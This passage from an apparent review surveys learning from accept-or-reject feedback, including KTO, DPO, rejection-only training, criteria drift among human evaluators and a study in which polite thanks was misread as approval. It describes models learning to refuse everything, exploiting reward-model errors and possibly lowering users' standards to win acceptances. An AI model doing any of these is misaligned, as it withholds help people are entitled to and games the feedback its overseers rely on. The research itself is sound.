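The result explains what the penalty is for, but it takes the reward as given, so if the reward model is wrong about what the user likes, p\* will be wrong in the same way. It also describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real network may only approximate. The "prior" p₀ measures how likely the original model is to produce a text, not how likely the user is to want it, and the two may have little to do with each other.

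Rewards are also not usually the logarithm of anyone's chance of acceptance. If an engineer used the chance of acceptance itself as the reward, with β still at 1, the plain summary would keep a probability of 0.47. The formula would still look like Bayes' rule, but it would no longer condition on the editor accepting the headline. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β. Its main practical benefit is probably that it distinguishes aiming at the wrong distribution from failing to reach the right one, since the two faults look alike from outside.

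### KTO: learning from single labelled outputs

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) does without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for outputs that carry only a label of desirable or undesirable. It relies on the formula for p\* in reverse: if training has raised the probability of a text relative to the original model, the model is behaving as if that text had a high reward. The implied reward is:

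s(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

KTO compares s(x) with a reference point z, and the loss for each output depends on its label:

Desirable: λ_D · [1 − σ(β · (s(x) − z))]

Undesirable: λ_U · [1 − σ(β · (z − s(x)))]

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by raising s for desirable outputs and reducing s for undesirable ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much the desirable and undesirable labels count.

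The shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. σ flattens in the same way, so KTO learns most from outputs close to the reference point. With β at 0.1, an output whose s is 50 away from z has less than 3% of the maximum influence on training. A long text can be that far away because s adds up over all its words.

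KTO limits the harm from wrong labels. If a model has learned to avoid a certain kind of answer and is then trained on one that somebody marked as desirable by accident, it hardly changes. However, KTO treats a correct label on a difficult example the same way, so Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may learn too little from complicated data.

The reference point is the baseline from the earlier discussion of what a rejection means. KTO sets it to the average of s over the model's current outputs, which is KL(p, p₀). This assumes that people compare an output with everything else the model might have written. Drawing fresh outputs to calculate the average would be slow, so KTO estimates it from a small batch of training examples. It matches each prompt with the output that belongs to the next prompt, averages s over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero.

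Nobody measured this baseline in real users, and Ethayarajh and colleagues think a value function based on gambling almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text. The case for KTO therefore depends on how well the trained models perform.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" mainly compares KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs where a person has said which is better. The experiments split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example for KTO, and used models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After the usual first stage of training on good example answers, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without that first stage, KTO was significantly better on two of the three Llama models and no different on the smaller Pythia models.

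The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where a model called Zephyr scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Removing the reference point from KTO reduced the score only to 49.5%, but replacing σ with its logarithm, which DPO uses, reduced it to 42.5%. The flattening of σ therefore seems to matter more than the reference point, at least on this test.

KTO can also work when one label is much more common than the other. The researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples for one Llama model, which left ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, and raised λ_D to 13.3 to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one output for each prompt, so no pairs remained. A judge preferred this model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, although the margins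 of error overlap.

All of these labels came from existing collections of comparisons and ratings. The better output in a pair counted as "desirable", even if a user who saw it alone would have rejected it. The experiments show that a model can learn well without pairs, but they did not test whether it learns well from people's judgments of single outputs.

### KTO since 2024

Later comparisons have mostly found that KTO and DPO perform similarly. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same data and code, changing only the training method. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows.

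| Parameters | Original model | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% |

(The 3-billion model scored badly because it often gave its answers in the wrong format.)

KTO was ahead at two sizes and behind at the other two. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO, including KTO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better. On general reasoning tests, the methods differed by less than half a percentage point at that size. The 13.5-point gap in the original work probably depended on the model and data it used.

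Results on computer programs are similar. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares KTO and DPO by training with each on the same pool of programs, labelled by whether they passed their tests. The resulting scores differed by at most 0.012 on each of seven measures.

A rough tie favors accept-or-reject feedback, since single labels are easier to collect than pairs. Developers have chosen KTO for this reason. *ToolRec* (2026) uses it for suggesting queries in on-device assistants, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

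*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which concerns thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, describes an alternative to KTO called Binary Classifier Optimization. This method trains the model as if s(x) were a classifier's score for telling good outputs from bad. Its loss doesn't flatten out for outputs that the model gets badly wrong, so the model can keep learning from difficult examples, but a mistaken label also has more influence than it would in KTO.

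### Learning from rejections alone

A rejection lowers the probability of one output but doesn't show which other outputs should become more likely. Suppose the system learns only that the editor never accepts the plain summary. Conditioning on this removes the summary and scales up the other outputs in proportion, which gives the pun a probability of 0.75 and the question 0.25. The pun is three times as likely as the question only because it was three times as likely under the original model.

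Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start from the fact that the chance of acceptance is one minus the chance of rejection. To move a model towards the conditioned distribution, one can maximise the average of P(accept | x) · log p(x) over texts from the original model. Writing E₀ for that average, we can split it into two parts:

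E₀[P(accept | x) · log p(x)] = E₀[log p(x)] − E₀[P(reject | x) · log p(x)]

The second part makes rejected texts less likely. The first is highest when the new model is identical to the original, and equals −KL(p₀, p) plus a constant. A penalty for leaving the original model is therefore already part of conditioning when we write it in terms of rejections. For rejected texts alone, the objective becomes:

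−(average of log p(x) over rejected texts) − β · KL(p₀, p)

In the headline example, the editor rejects 70% of headlines. Setting β to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, gives exactly the conditioned probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A β of 2, which is a more cautious choice, gives 0.43, 0.39 and 0.19. At β = 1, no model is best, because the objective keeps improving as the probability of the plain summary gets closer to zero.

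With accepted texts alone this problem doesn't arise, because probabilities can't rise above one. The full method combines both kinds of feedback:

α · (average of log p(x) over accepted texts) − (1 − α) · (average of log p(x) over rejected texts) − β · KL(p₀, p)

Training uses only acceptances when α is 1 and only rejections when α is 0. In simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from rejections alone needed a β above 1, as the algebra predicts, while learning from acceptances alone worked at any β they tried.

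They also trained a robot policy to stack objects, using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. A program had labelled the steps in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24, and giving the accepted steps extra weight raised this only to 26. Penalising the rejected steps raised it to 77, and using both kinds of label raised it to 93. The researchers had arranged the data to make the effect strong, but the reason for it applies more widely. The recordings already contained plenty of good behaviour to imitate, and the policy learned from the rejections which behaviour to avoid.

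In a test on Gemma 2B, a small language model, training on only acceptances or only rejections improved the model, and training on both improved it fastest. A reward model provided the labels by ranking four answers to each prompt and accepting the top two. With both kinds of label, the language model eventually began to exploit the reward model's errors, and a separate judge rated its answers lower.

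### Penalising wrong answers in mathematics

The best-known evidence for learning from rejections comes from mathematical reasoning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the model learned only from its correct attempts, one only from its incorrect attempts, and others from both.

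The researchers measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 measures how many problems the model can still solve when given many attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
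|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct attempts weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on incorrect attempts improved by 12.5 points at Pass@1, almost as much as the models trained on both correct and incorrect attempts. It also kept its ability to find a solution within 256 attempts, while the model trained only on correct attempts lost some of that ability. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less reliable because the set has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

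Unlike a user, whose expectations may rise as the answers improve, the answer checker applies one fixed criterion and gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. It can also judge many more answers than a person can. Each training batch contained 8,192 attempts, which would take a person almost 23 hours to judge at ten seconds each. The result shows how much a model can learn from a very large number of reliable rejections.

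How well it works to make wrong answers less likely also depends on what the model could already do. Before this training, the model solved 63% of the MATH problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts, so when a wrong answer became less likely, much of that probability could shift to right answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the training as refining what the model already knows, and they chose Qwen models because these were already strong at reasoning.

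### Where the probability goes

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They give each possible token a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. When training penalises a token *y* with probability π(*y*), the scores change in these proportions:

Penalised token *y*: −π(*y*) · (1 − π(*y*))

Any other token *v*: +π(*y*) · π(*v*)

The other tokens' scores therefore rise in proportion to how likely those tokens already were. A change in score multiplies a token's probability, so this favours likely tokens more than conditioning does. As an example, we can apply the formula once, with a step size of 5, to three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

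| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After penalising the first | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| After penalising the third | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Penalising the first token leaves the second more than five times as likely as the third, whereas conditioning would have kept the ratio at three. Penalising the third token makes the most likely token even more likely, and the second loses probability although nobody rejected it. Researchers call this the *squeezing effect*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that it can spread from the training prompt to the model's answers to other prompts.

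Zhu and colleagues found that penalising rejected outputs preserved variety, while *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such penalties shift probability towards outputs that were already likely and lead to an irreversible collapse. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how likely the rejected output was. A model that learns from its own mistakes will often be penalised for things it was inclined to write, which frees up probability for alternatives. When a model trains on a fixed collection, the rejected texts may already be very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the problem to these texts and proposes weakening the penalty only for them.

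*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by changing the weight of particular tokens. Stronger penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers made the model's output more varied, and stronger penalties on unlikely ones made it less varied.

They also repeated the training on incorrect attempts alone with three models, and the results were much less encouraging. It helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than using both kinds of attempt. It damaged the reasoning of a Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and ended up writing garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Training on correct attempts alone taught the same model to guess answers without working them out.

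Zhu and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this when their model got worse after hundreds of training steps on incorrect attempts alone. They used no KL penalty to keep the model close to the original, because training worked better without one. That is probably fine for a short run in which the model stops making a mistake and so stops being penalised for it. A longer run needs either the KL penalty from Abdolmaleki's method or some correct answers. Giving correct attempts a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline, and Tang and colleagues got their best results when correct attempts had half the weight of incorrect ones.

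In work from 2026, rejections still play a large role alongside other feedback. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the direction of each training update with the directions that good and bad attempts would have produced separately. The updates were closer to the direction from bad attempts, at an average angle of 28 degrees, than to the direction from good attempts, at 40.5 degrees. In *ReNIO* (2026), a student model learned more from its incorrect attempts than from its correct ones, but it also had guidance from a teacher model, so rejections were not its only feedback.

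The model also learns more from some mistakes than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because these are more instructive than obvious errors. The same is probably true of a user's verdicts, so the system should learn more when the editor rejects a nearly right headline than when the editor rejects gibberish.

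### When the safest output is no output

Rejections can also teach a model to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents as the inaction trap, where an agent that learns only from penalties can avoid them most easily by not acting. For a language model, the equivalent is declining every request.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that the penalty for moving away from the original model may not stop a model from learning to refuse everything. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. A model that is right 35% of the time scores −0.3 on average, so refusing everything would gain 0.3. If the original model refuses 1% of the time, a model that always refuses has a KL divergence from it of log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is this divergence times a weight β, so if β is below 0.065, always refusing scores better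 than leaving the model unchanged.

The remedy in *RLVP* is to reward the agent mainly for completing the task and use penalties only to shape how it does so. Acceptances can provide that reward for a language model, as long as users don't also accept refusals. If the interface records only rejections, designers need to count an unhelpful refusal as a rejection.

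## Criteria that change while the user is looking

A system usually treats all of a user's verdicts as evidence about one fixed criterion, whether it narrows down a list of criteria or trains a language model. If the criterion changes partway through, the early verdicts reflect something the user no longer wants.

### Grading outputs to find the criteria

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a tool for people who have too many language-model outputs to check by hand. A language model suggests criteria in plain words, which the user can edit, and writes several automatic checks for each. The user grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the grades.

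Nine practitioners who used language models at work tried the tool on 100 tweets, from which a model had to extract named entities such as companies. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, at first gave a thumbs down to any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another participant, who noticed that some outputs had "#Nike" and others "Nike" and had to work out whether this mattered, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

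Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find their criteria. Grading first helped, but people who did so still refined their criteria when they graded more.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades. A system that treats such a grade as new evidence counts the earlier opinion twice. Such grades also make the user's criterion look more stable than it is, so consistent grades within one session are weak evidence that the criterion is fixed.

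Old approvals can also cause problems because EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs up meets every criterion. Suppose a user approves an output containing "#Nike" and later adds a rule against hashtags. A correct check for the new rule would fail the approved output, so EvalGen would rank that check lower if the old grade still counts.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because the criteria adapted to the outputs and a new model would produce different outputs. Their sessions, which lasted 75 minutes at most, were too short to test this. The problem is older than language models. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, found that people's idea of a category such as spam changed as they labelled examples of it. Tools that helped them organise and revise their labels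 made the labels more consistent.

### Refining a criterion or overfitting to examples

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), separated the criteria people write before seeing any output from those they write afterwards. Its participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had previously received help with their diet or with maths. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight. They wrote criteria for a good answer from the request alone, then read three answers and revised or added to their criteria.

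Users wrote some of the new criteria in response to mistakes. For example, one dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other new criteria reflected features the answers already had, such as bulleted lists. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The criteria of experts and lay users also became more alike.

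Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real criteria drift or something closer to *overfitting*, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. A dietitian's revised criteria might likewise suit these three answers but not a fourth.

The researchers can't answer this question from their study because everyone read the same three answers. If half the participants had read a different three, they could have checked whether both halves arrived at similar criteria. It would also have helped to give some people a second attempt without showing them any answers, since some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think.

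### Discovery, construction and order

Suppose the magazine editor rejects several busy photographs with faces in them, and later accepts some very similar ones. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Discovery.** The editor wanted a face all along but needed examples to recognise this, so the early rejections were mistakes.
- **Construction.** The editor began with only a general wish for a striking cover, and formed a preference for faces from the photographs they saw.
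- **Order.** The editor accepted the later photographs because they came after a run of dull landscapes, and would have rejected them in a different order.

The verdicts are the same in each case, so the system can't tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone.

Psychologists have good evidence that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, explains the idea with a borrowed joke about a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Another umpire in the joke calls the pitches as he sees them, and a third calls them as they are.

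The main evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When people had to choose one, they picked each about equally often. When they had to name their lowest selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher.

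If people had a fixed preference and reported it with random mistakes, the mistakes should go in both directions, but here they went overwhelmingly in one. A likely reason is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. In a later experiment, replacing the cash with prizes such as cinema passes reduced these reversals from 41% to 24%.

Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. Slovic recounts that it persisted despite larger payoffs and clearer instructions, but that two later experiments removed it with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may therefore help people settle on a preference, or it may just teach them to avoid the penalties.

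A constructed preference may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, before and after choosing between two imaginary offers. After choosing, the students rated the chosen job's features more favourably and the other job's features less favourably. A week later the ratings had returned to their original levels, and in a second experiment they did so within 15 minutes.

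Only some of the changes reversed. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance students gave to their chosen job's weak points fell from 5.7 to about 4.6, and it was still only 4.75 a week later. So a criterion formed in one session may or may not carry over to the next.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test the explanations by randomly dividing people into groups, showing each group different outputs or the same outputs in a different order, and then asking everyone to judge the same new outputs. They need separate groups because someone who has already seen a set of photographs can't go back to seeing them for the first time.

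| Test | Discovery | Construction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs in a different order | Same later verdicts | Same, if people weigh everything they saw | Different |
| Different outputs | Same | Different | Different |
| Another test weeks later | Same | May have faded | Depends on the new order |

These are only tendencies. Order can affect how someone constructs a criterion, and a person may discover part of a criterion and construct the rest.

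Some outputs also need to be shown more than once, because people are inconsistent even when nothing has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the quality of seven research ideas from 0 to 10, and to do so again, typically about three weeks later. One idea was the same both times, and the random error in a single rating of it was about 1.6 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, an idea that deserves a rating one point above a researcher's cut-off would be rated below it about a quarter of the time.

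The relative importance these researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Neither the position of the repeated idea nor the quality of the ideas before it significantly affected its rating, though a study of this size could miss a modest effect. The researchers seem more likely to have applied a settled criterion inconsistently than to have formed one while rating. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because the researchers were judging ideas in their own field, whereas EvalGen's users had to devise rules for an unfamiliar task. Drift is probably a bigger problem when the task is new to the user.

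Repeating outputs also helps identify rising expectations, which affect how the user judges everything they see. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the share of voters who rated both of two AI answers bad rose by 1.4 points a month for models that hadn't changed. Correcting for votes on other unchanged models reduced the rise to 0.19 points a month.

Greater confidence is not a reliable sign that users have discovered what they want. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbot answers became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but did not necessarily judge more accurately.

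### What happens to old verdicts

With a fixed criterion *c* and independent verdicts *v*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*c* | *v₁* … *vₜ*) ∝ P(*c*) · P(*v₁* | *c*) · P(*v₂* | *c*) · … · P(*vₜ* | *c*)

Every past verdict contributes a factor that never expires, as in TINDER's prior.

If the user's criterion is fixed and they are still discovering it, this formula is right as long as the likelihoods allow for more mistakes early on. Suppose an unsure editor rejects a busy scene with probability 0.6 if they want calm (A) and 0.5 if they want a face (B). The rejection then raises the odds of A by only a fifth, whereas the earlier figures of 0.9 and 0.3 tripled them. One EvalGen participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Ignoring the first 20 verdicts would serve a similar purpose.

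If the order of the outputs explains the change in verdicts, the likelihood should include what the user has just seen. It becomes P(*vₜ* | *c*, *xₜ*, *xₜ₋₁*), where *xₜ* is the output in round *t*, and it can include earlier outputs too. The old verdicts are still valid evidence about *c* once the system has corrected for their context. A designer who can't estimate the correction can at least shuffle the outputs, so that the same kind of photograph doesn't always follow the dull ones.

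Construction is harder to handle because *c* itself changes. One approach is to discount old verdicts by raising each likelihood to a power that shrinks with age:

P(*c*) · P(*v₁* | *c*)^(γᵗ⁻¹) · P(*v₂* | *c*)^(γᵗ⁻²) · … · P(*vₜ* | *c*)

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and the latest verdict always has full weight. Another approach models the change directly. Before each new verdict, the system moves a little probability from each criterion to the others, in case the user has changed their mind, and then updates on the verdict with Bayes' rule.

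To compare these approaches, suppose the editor first wants calm and rejects ten busy scenes with faces. They then start to want a face. Over the next ten busy scenes, they accept two and reject one, repeat this twice more, and accept the last. As before, each rejection triples the odds of A and each acceptance divides them by seven.

| Treatment of old verdicts | Probability of calm after 10 verdicts | After 20 verdicts |
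|---|---|---|
| All count fully | 99.998% | 66% |
| Each loses 20% of its weight per round (γ = 0.8) | 99.3% | 2% |
| 5% chance of a change before each verdict | 97% | 3% |

The full product still makes it probable that the editor wants calm, although seven of the last ten verdicts favour a face. Both alternatives correct this quickly, but they work less well for an editor who never changes. With γ at 0.8, all past verdicts together count for no more than five fresh ones, so the odds of A can't rise above 3⁵, or 243 to 1, however many busy scenes the editor rejects.

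### Learning a target that moves

*A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin, 2022) analyzes how much harder learning becomes when the target changes. It extends the framework of Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, in which the user corrects each wrong proposal and each response is right with probability *p*.

The target may move up to B times in R rounds. The system knows which moves are possible, and there are at most Δ of them from any one criterion. It still multiplies the weights of the candidates after each response, but it then passes some of each candidate's weight to the criteria that the user could move to next. If there are N criteria, the expected number of rounds in which the system proposes the wrong one is at most:

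[log₂ N + B · log₂ Δ + R · H(B/R)] / (1 − H(*p*))

The first term is the information needed to find the original target, the second to find where the target went each time it moved, and the third to find when it moved. H is the same measure of uncertainty as before, and the denominator accounts for mistaken responses.

With 1,024 criteria and 100 rounds, the bound gives these numbers of wrong proposals:

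| Target | All responses correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 10 | 19 |
| Moves twice, each time to one of four similar criteria | 28 | 53 |
| Moves twice, each time to any criterion | 44 | 83 |

The system makes many mistakes even when the user changes their mind only twice, especially if it has no information about what they might want next. Gao and colleagues also prove that for some problems every algorithm makes about as many. The system makes fewer mistakes when the user switches between a few fixed criteria, such as an editor with one taste for news issues and another for holiday issues. Once the system has learned both, it only has to detect each switch. However, its computing time grows very quickly with the number of criteria.

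These results are optimistic for accept-or-reject learning because a correction gives the system more information than a rejection. If the editor wants one exact combination of features, each rejection rules out only one candidate. A change of mind can make rejected candidates possible again, so the system might never catch up with what the editor currently wants.

### Helping users reflect before they judge

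Instead of following a moving criterion, a system can try to help the user settle it first. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that learns what someone means by a value such as respect. It works through a conversation:

1. The system shows a few contrasting examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the user explains whether each one is respectful.
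2. A language model guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user confirms or corrects the guess, and can go back and judge the examples again.
4. The system asks about further examples where it is least sure of the user's verdict.

A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict the user's verdicts on new examples.

In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples was respectful towards its neighbours. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in accidents where either choice could hurt someone. The researchers compared the system with a language model given only the explanations from before the reflection step. Reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the first study (averaged over respectful and disrespectful examples) and from 53% to 65% in the second. The second gain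 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27 points.

The dialogue was not always better than collecting more labels. A small neural network trained on 30 plain labels from each person scored 59% in the first study but 79% in the second.

Participants said in interviews that their definitions of respect had changed. Many began with simple ideas, such as staying in one's own orchard, and revised them after seeing examples or suggestions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the same two studies and states that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions.

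This complicates the accuracy results, because participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed someone's definition, the comparison model relied on explanations that no longer applied. The full system may have scored higher because it captured people's definitions better, or because people adopted features it had suggested. It also had more information from each person.

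Blair and colleagues point out that reflection helped in the second study even though people's opinions were more fixed and only one of the nine rejudged the examples. That is some evidence that reflection helped people communicate their opinions rather than change them, but people can change their minds without rejudging the examples. A stronger test would have some people label the test examples before the dialogue and would give different people different suggestions.

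A system that helps someone form a criterion will inevitably influence it, and even a plain accept-or-reject system does so through the outputs it shows. The two EvalGen users who relaxed their rule about proper nouns brought it closer to what the model could already do. This would raise the acceptance rate without improving the outputs. A system trained only to maximise acceptances could succeed by lowering its users' standards. The bound for moving targets doesn't account for this, because it measures only whether a proposal matches what the user wants at the time.

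Influence can also be helpful. Someone buying hiking boots chooses better after learning that boots run narrow or wide, and few people would want a system to withhold this to preserve their original criterion. The objection is strongest when the system's suggestions are selective or when users don't notice that their standards have changed.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. A designer could keep that first version and ask the user to confirm each later change. Users could then still revise their criteria as they learn, and a gradual lowering of standards would be easier to spot. The designer could also vary the suggestions between users to test whether people mostly end up wanting whatever the system suggested. If they do, their verdicts are weak evidence of what they would have wanted without the suggestions.

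## When verdicts do not match results

Even without criteria drift, a user can accept an output that fails their criterion. They may be thanking the system for trying, or may have no way to tell whether the task succeeded. A system that trains on acceptances may also learn to produce outputs that people accept whether or not they are good.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives detailed evidence on politeness and on results that users can't see. In 127 simulated runs of up to a year, a small language model works by day and trains at night on the attempts that a judge has accepted.

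### Learning overnight from accepted attempts

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Each day the model attempts 30 shopping requests, each ending with a purchase or after 15 steps. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matches the request, and Kongsilp counts anything below 50 as a failure. A simulated user then reacts in words.

A judge selects the attempts the model should learn from. At night the system trains the model to imitate them, along with recent selections from earlier nights. The model, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, is also tested regularly on 50 requests that it never trains on.

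Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of lessons chosen by WebShop's own score, it bought something in 99% of them, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. The experiments therefore mainly measure whether the model learns to press "Buy Now" and keeps doing it.

Kongsilp first compared four judges, and a model that never trained, over 14 days with up to five runs each.

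| Judge | How it chooses lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's score is at least 50 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user chose to praise the result | 42 |
| The model alone | It reviews its own attempt | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | It reviews its own attempt and the reaction | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

The stated verdict is an ideal form of accept-or-reject learning because the judge knows which reaction the user meant to give, and the user praises only a fully correct purchase. None of its lessons was a failure, but each run got at most seven lessons in two weeks, and two of the five runs hardly improved.

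The model was a poor judge of its own work. Its scores rose for about a week and then fell, even when it could use the user's words. In five runs that lasted a year, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. A run that used the true outcome instead of the model's judgment ended the year at 61.

### Thanks for trying

Real users don't choose a reaction from a list, so a system has to interpret what they write. Kongsilp trained a second small model to classify each reaction as yes, no or unclear. It receives the request and the reaction but no information about the attempt. An attempt becomes a lesson if the reaction is a yes. After a no, the first model tries once more, and that attempt becomes a lesson if the next reaction is a yes.

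The first version of the reader learned from about 40,000 real reactions to chatbots, each labeled for satisfaction. With a simulated user who reacted plainly, its five runs averaged 40 on day 14. But when Kongsilp tried it on harder reactions, it treated warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

For the second version of the reader, a much larger model labelled reactions from six data sets and wrote extra examples of politeness, vagueness and sarcasm. The reader still rated only how good the result was, so a reaction without a complaint could pass as approval.

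Kongsilp tested it with a more realistic simulated user, who often gives up politely when the model buys nothing. In one attempt the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence.

Two of the five runs did nearly as well as the runs judged by the true outcome. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of the three learned from between one and three failures that had ended in polite thanks. A run with a reader had at most six lessons that night, so one bad lesson could make up most of the training. A model that has learned not to buy anything produces more failures, and some of those also end in thanks. In the end, failed attempts made up at least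 96% of everything these three runs learned from.

The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, only if it is, rates how good the result was. Thanks for trying, sarcasm and moving on without comment do not count as clear verdicts. On the same set of recorded reactions, the third version classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

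This comparison probably makes the third version look better than it is. Kongsilp built that version after seeing the collapse, and the labelling guide for it contained an example almost identical to the loafers reaction. Using a larger model to interpret reactions might not solve the problem either. The large model that supplied the labels classified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as a yes, even though it had written them.

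Still, four of the five runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored with the true outcome. The fifth run learned on the first night from one output that politely gave up, and its score fell to 0.

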